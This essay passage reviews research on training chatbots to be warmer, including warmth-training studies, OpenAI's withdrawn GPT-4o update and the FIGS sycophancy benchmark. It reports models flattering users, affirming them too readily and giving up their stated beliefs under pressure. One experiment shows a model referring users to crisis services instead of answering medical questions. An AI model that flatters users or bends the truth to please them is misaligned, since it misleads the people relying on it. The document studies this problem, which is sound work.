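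The warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length lowered the average increase only slightly, to 6.99 points. They mostly did as well as the original models on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test.

Excluding refusals from the medical scores may have exaggerated how much accuracy the Llama models lost. The original Llama-70B refused 633 medical prompts, compared with 50 for the warm version. If the refused questions were unusually hard, the warm version was scored on hard questions that didn't count toward the original's score. This can't explain the results for Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, which rarely refused medical questions and lost the most accuracy.

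Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that most of the damage came from the training data. Using 15,870 conversations from the same source, they trained one copy of each of three models, all with about 8 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's original replies and another copy on warm rewrites. Accuracy on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones.

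That objection is serious because the warm rewrites did no more harm than the original text. But it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models stayed accurate after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations. Two of these three tests were multiple choice, which gives a model less room to soften or hedge an answer. Llama-8B was the only model in both studies, and its accuracy on unmodified questions had barely changed in the earlier study.

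The two results are compatible if retraining on old chat logs harms small models whatever the tone, and a very warm style does further harm to some larger ones. Neither paper tested warmth training on a 2026 frontier model.

### What this says about rewarding warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate rewritten examples, not to learn from raters' choices. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model becomes warmer, whatever the developer's reason, but it doesn't show that raters would choose a warm wrong answer over a cold right one. The researchers suggest that raters may implicitly do so, but also that models may have learned the conflict between kindness and honesty from human conversation, where people soften hard truths and tell white lies.

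The instructions for rewriting also combined warmth with the validation and reassurance of a close friend. A good doctor can be warm while telling you that you are wrong, and training on replies like the doctor's might have reduced accuracy less.

The four main tests had factual answers and did not measure moral judgment, so we can't tell whether a warmer model would be less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. It might just agree more with whatever the user thinks. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Ordinary chatbots already tend to do this. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

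If warmth has the same effect on moral questions, a preference for sympathetic answers could change a chatbot's verdicts without consistently pushing them toward either duties or outcomes. The chatbot would tell a user who wanted to cut off his brother that this was reasonable, and would say the same to a user who wanted to forgive his brother.

### How users changed ChatGPT's tone

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

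| Signal | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users | Added them as a new reward signal in training |
| Trials with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model | Treated them as a reason to release it |
| Expert testers, some of whom felt the model was slightly off | Released the model despite their doubts |
| Users' feedback after the release | Used it, with internal signals, in deciding to withdraw the model |

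OpenAI says that the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that training on ordinary users' reactions can change a model's character. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings alone, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A thumbs-up also doesn't show whether the user liked the answer because it was kind or because it agreed with them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* notes that matching a user's stated view often earns higher preference ratings, so users could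 have produced this result without disliking detached answers.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it felt too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company made the model less formal and had it use phrases such as "good question" more often. OpenAI said flattery did not increase in its internal tests. It also let paying subscribers keep using GPT-4o (Willison, 2025).

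In November 2025, OpenAI announced a "warmer" default model in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), saying it had "heard clearly from users" that AI should be enjoyable to talk to.

These complaints are hard to interpret as distrust. People used to GPT-4o may have missed a familiar companion, and those who liked GPT-5's brisker style had less reason to comment.

The complaints also bypassed preference data and the reward model. Managers can read complaints and decide to change the tone themselves, sometimes without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 update that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth in their settings, so someone who prefers a cooler style no longer has to accept the style other people preferred.

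### Setting character in writing

Anthropic puts more emphasis on written principles. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues say they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. By good values they mean "genuine care and ethical motivation" and the practical wisdom to apply them. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that Askell had confirmed that the company used an earlier, leaked version to train Claude.

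Unlike a thumbs-up, a written principle can include reasons and exceptions. For example, a developer can write that Claude should comfort a grieving user but not agree that the doctors caused her father's death if the evidence suggests otherwise. Critics can also object to a published principle, whereas they may never learn about a preference hidden in millions of ratings.

But the people who write the principles may share the raters' tastes, and if they dislike a detached style, they can make every answer warmer by adding one sentence. Instructing a model to be warm and truthful also doesn't guarantee that it will learn to be both. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce warm replies, with written instructions to preserve every fact, yet models trained on those replies became less accurate.

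The companies also differ less than it first appears. OpenAI has its own written principles, the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". According to a summary by OpenAI, the Model Spec describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In its statement on the GPT-4o rollback, the company said it starts from these principles and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them.

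OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though sycophancy already violated its Model Spec. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. In August 2026, OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should respond to false or unsupported premises, a task on which Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did especially badly.

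### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Coldness also has drawbacks. A woman who has just received a frightening diagnosis may stop reading a reply that ignores her fear, or not mention another symptom in her next message. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training on warm rewrites of ChatGPT's replies raised Llama's score for answering mental-health questions from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek's from 3.55 to 4.49, while Qwen's barely changed. Training on the original replies lowered all three scores. However, an AI judge gave these scores, so they show only that the answers seemed more supportive, not whether they helped anyone in distress feel or cope better.

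Models may also need to learn to handle emotion to be useful. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The accuracy of a version trained to be warm, on data closer to the test questions, fell only from 53 to 49 percent.

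Warmth is also different from agreement. Suppose a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, and she insists that he did it on purpose. A chatbot can acknowledge her frustration and still tell her that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it scores sycophancy separately from how well a model responds to a user's feelings and choices.

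The researchers tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and often pressed for a particular answer. Another model judged the transcripts. The researchers compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first, and for four of the models they also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each of two models failed.

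| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled feelings or choices | GPT-6-Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6-Astra: mishandled feelings or choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

Asking only for accuracy greatly reduced sycophancy, but the models then often ignored or misdescribed what the user had shared. A rater who marked those replies down would be noticing a real fault. The combined prompt avoided most of these failures and still cut sycophancy by more than half in these two models, though the accuracy-first prompt always produced the least sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted the combined prompt by hand to score well under their own rules, so it might work less well elsewhere.

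Shi and colleagues tried to train models to match their tone to the task. They assembled 4,803 examples with answers that were direct for mathematics, firm when a user pressed a false claim, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on warm answers to all the same questions.

The uniformly warm copies lost about half a point of accuracy, on average, on questions about trivia, common falsehoods and medicine. That suggests warmth need not make a model much worse at recalling facts when the training data suits the task. But on an honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, their scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. With matched tones, Llama lost 8 points, DeepSeek lost 6 and Qwen gained 20.

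Matching the tone therefore seems better for honesty than constant warmth, although this finding rests on only 125 questions. Llama was still sycophantic after this training, resisting the user's view just 9.6 percent of the time on a separate test, up from 3.7 percent. The training examples also came from sources chosen to match the skills being tested, so the models may do worse on unfamiliar questions.

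Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other approaches, which they did not test. Developers could train models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or reward warmth and accuracy together. Rewarding empathy without a separate reward for accuracy looks riskier. In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a reward centered on empathy, plus terms for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its own beliefs. This was a single training run, but it comes closer than the rewriting experiments to what might happen if raters consistently preferred sympathetic answers and nobody checked their accuracy.
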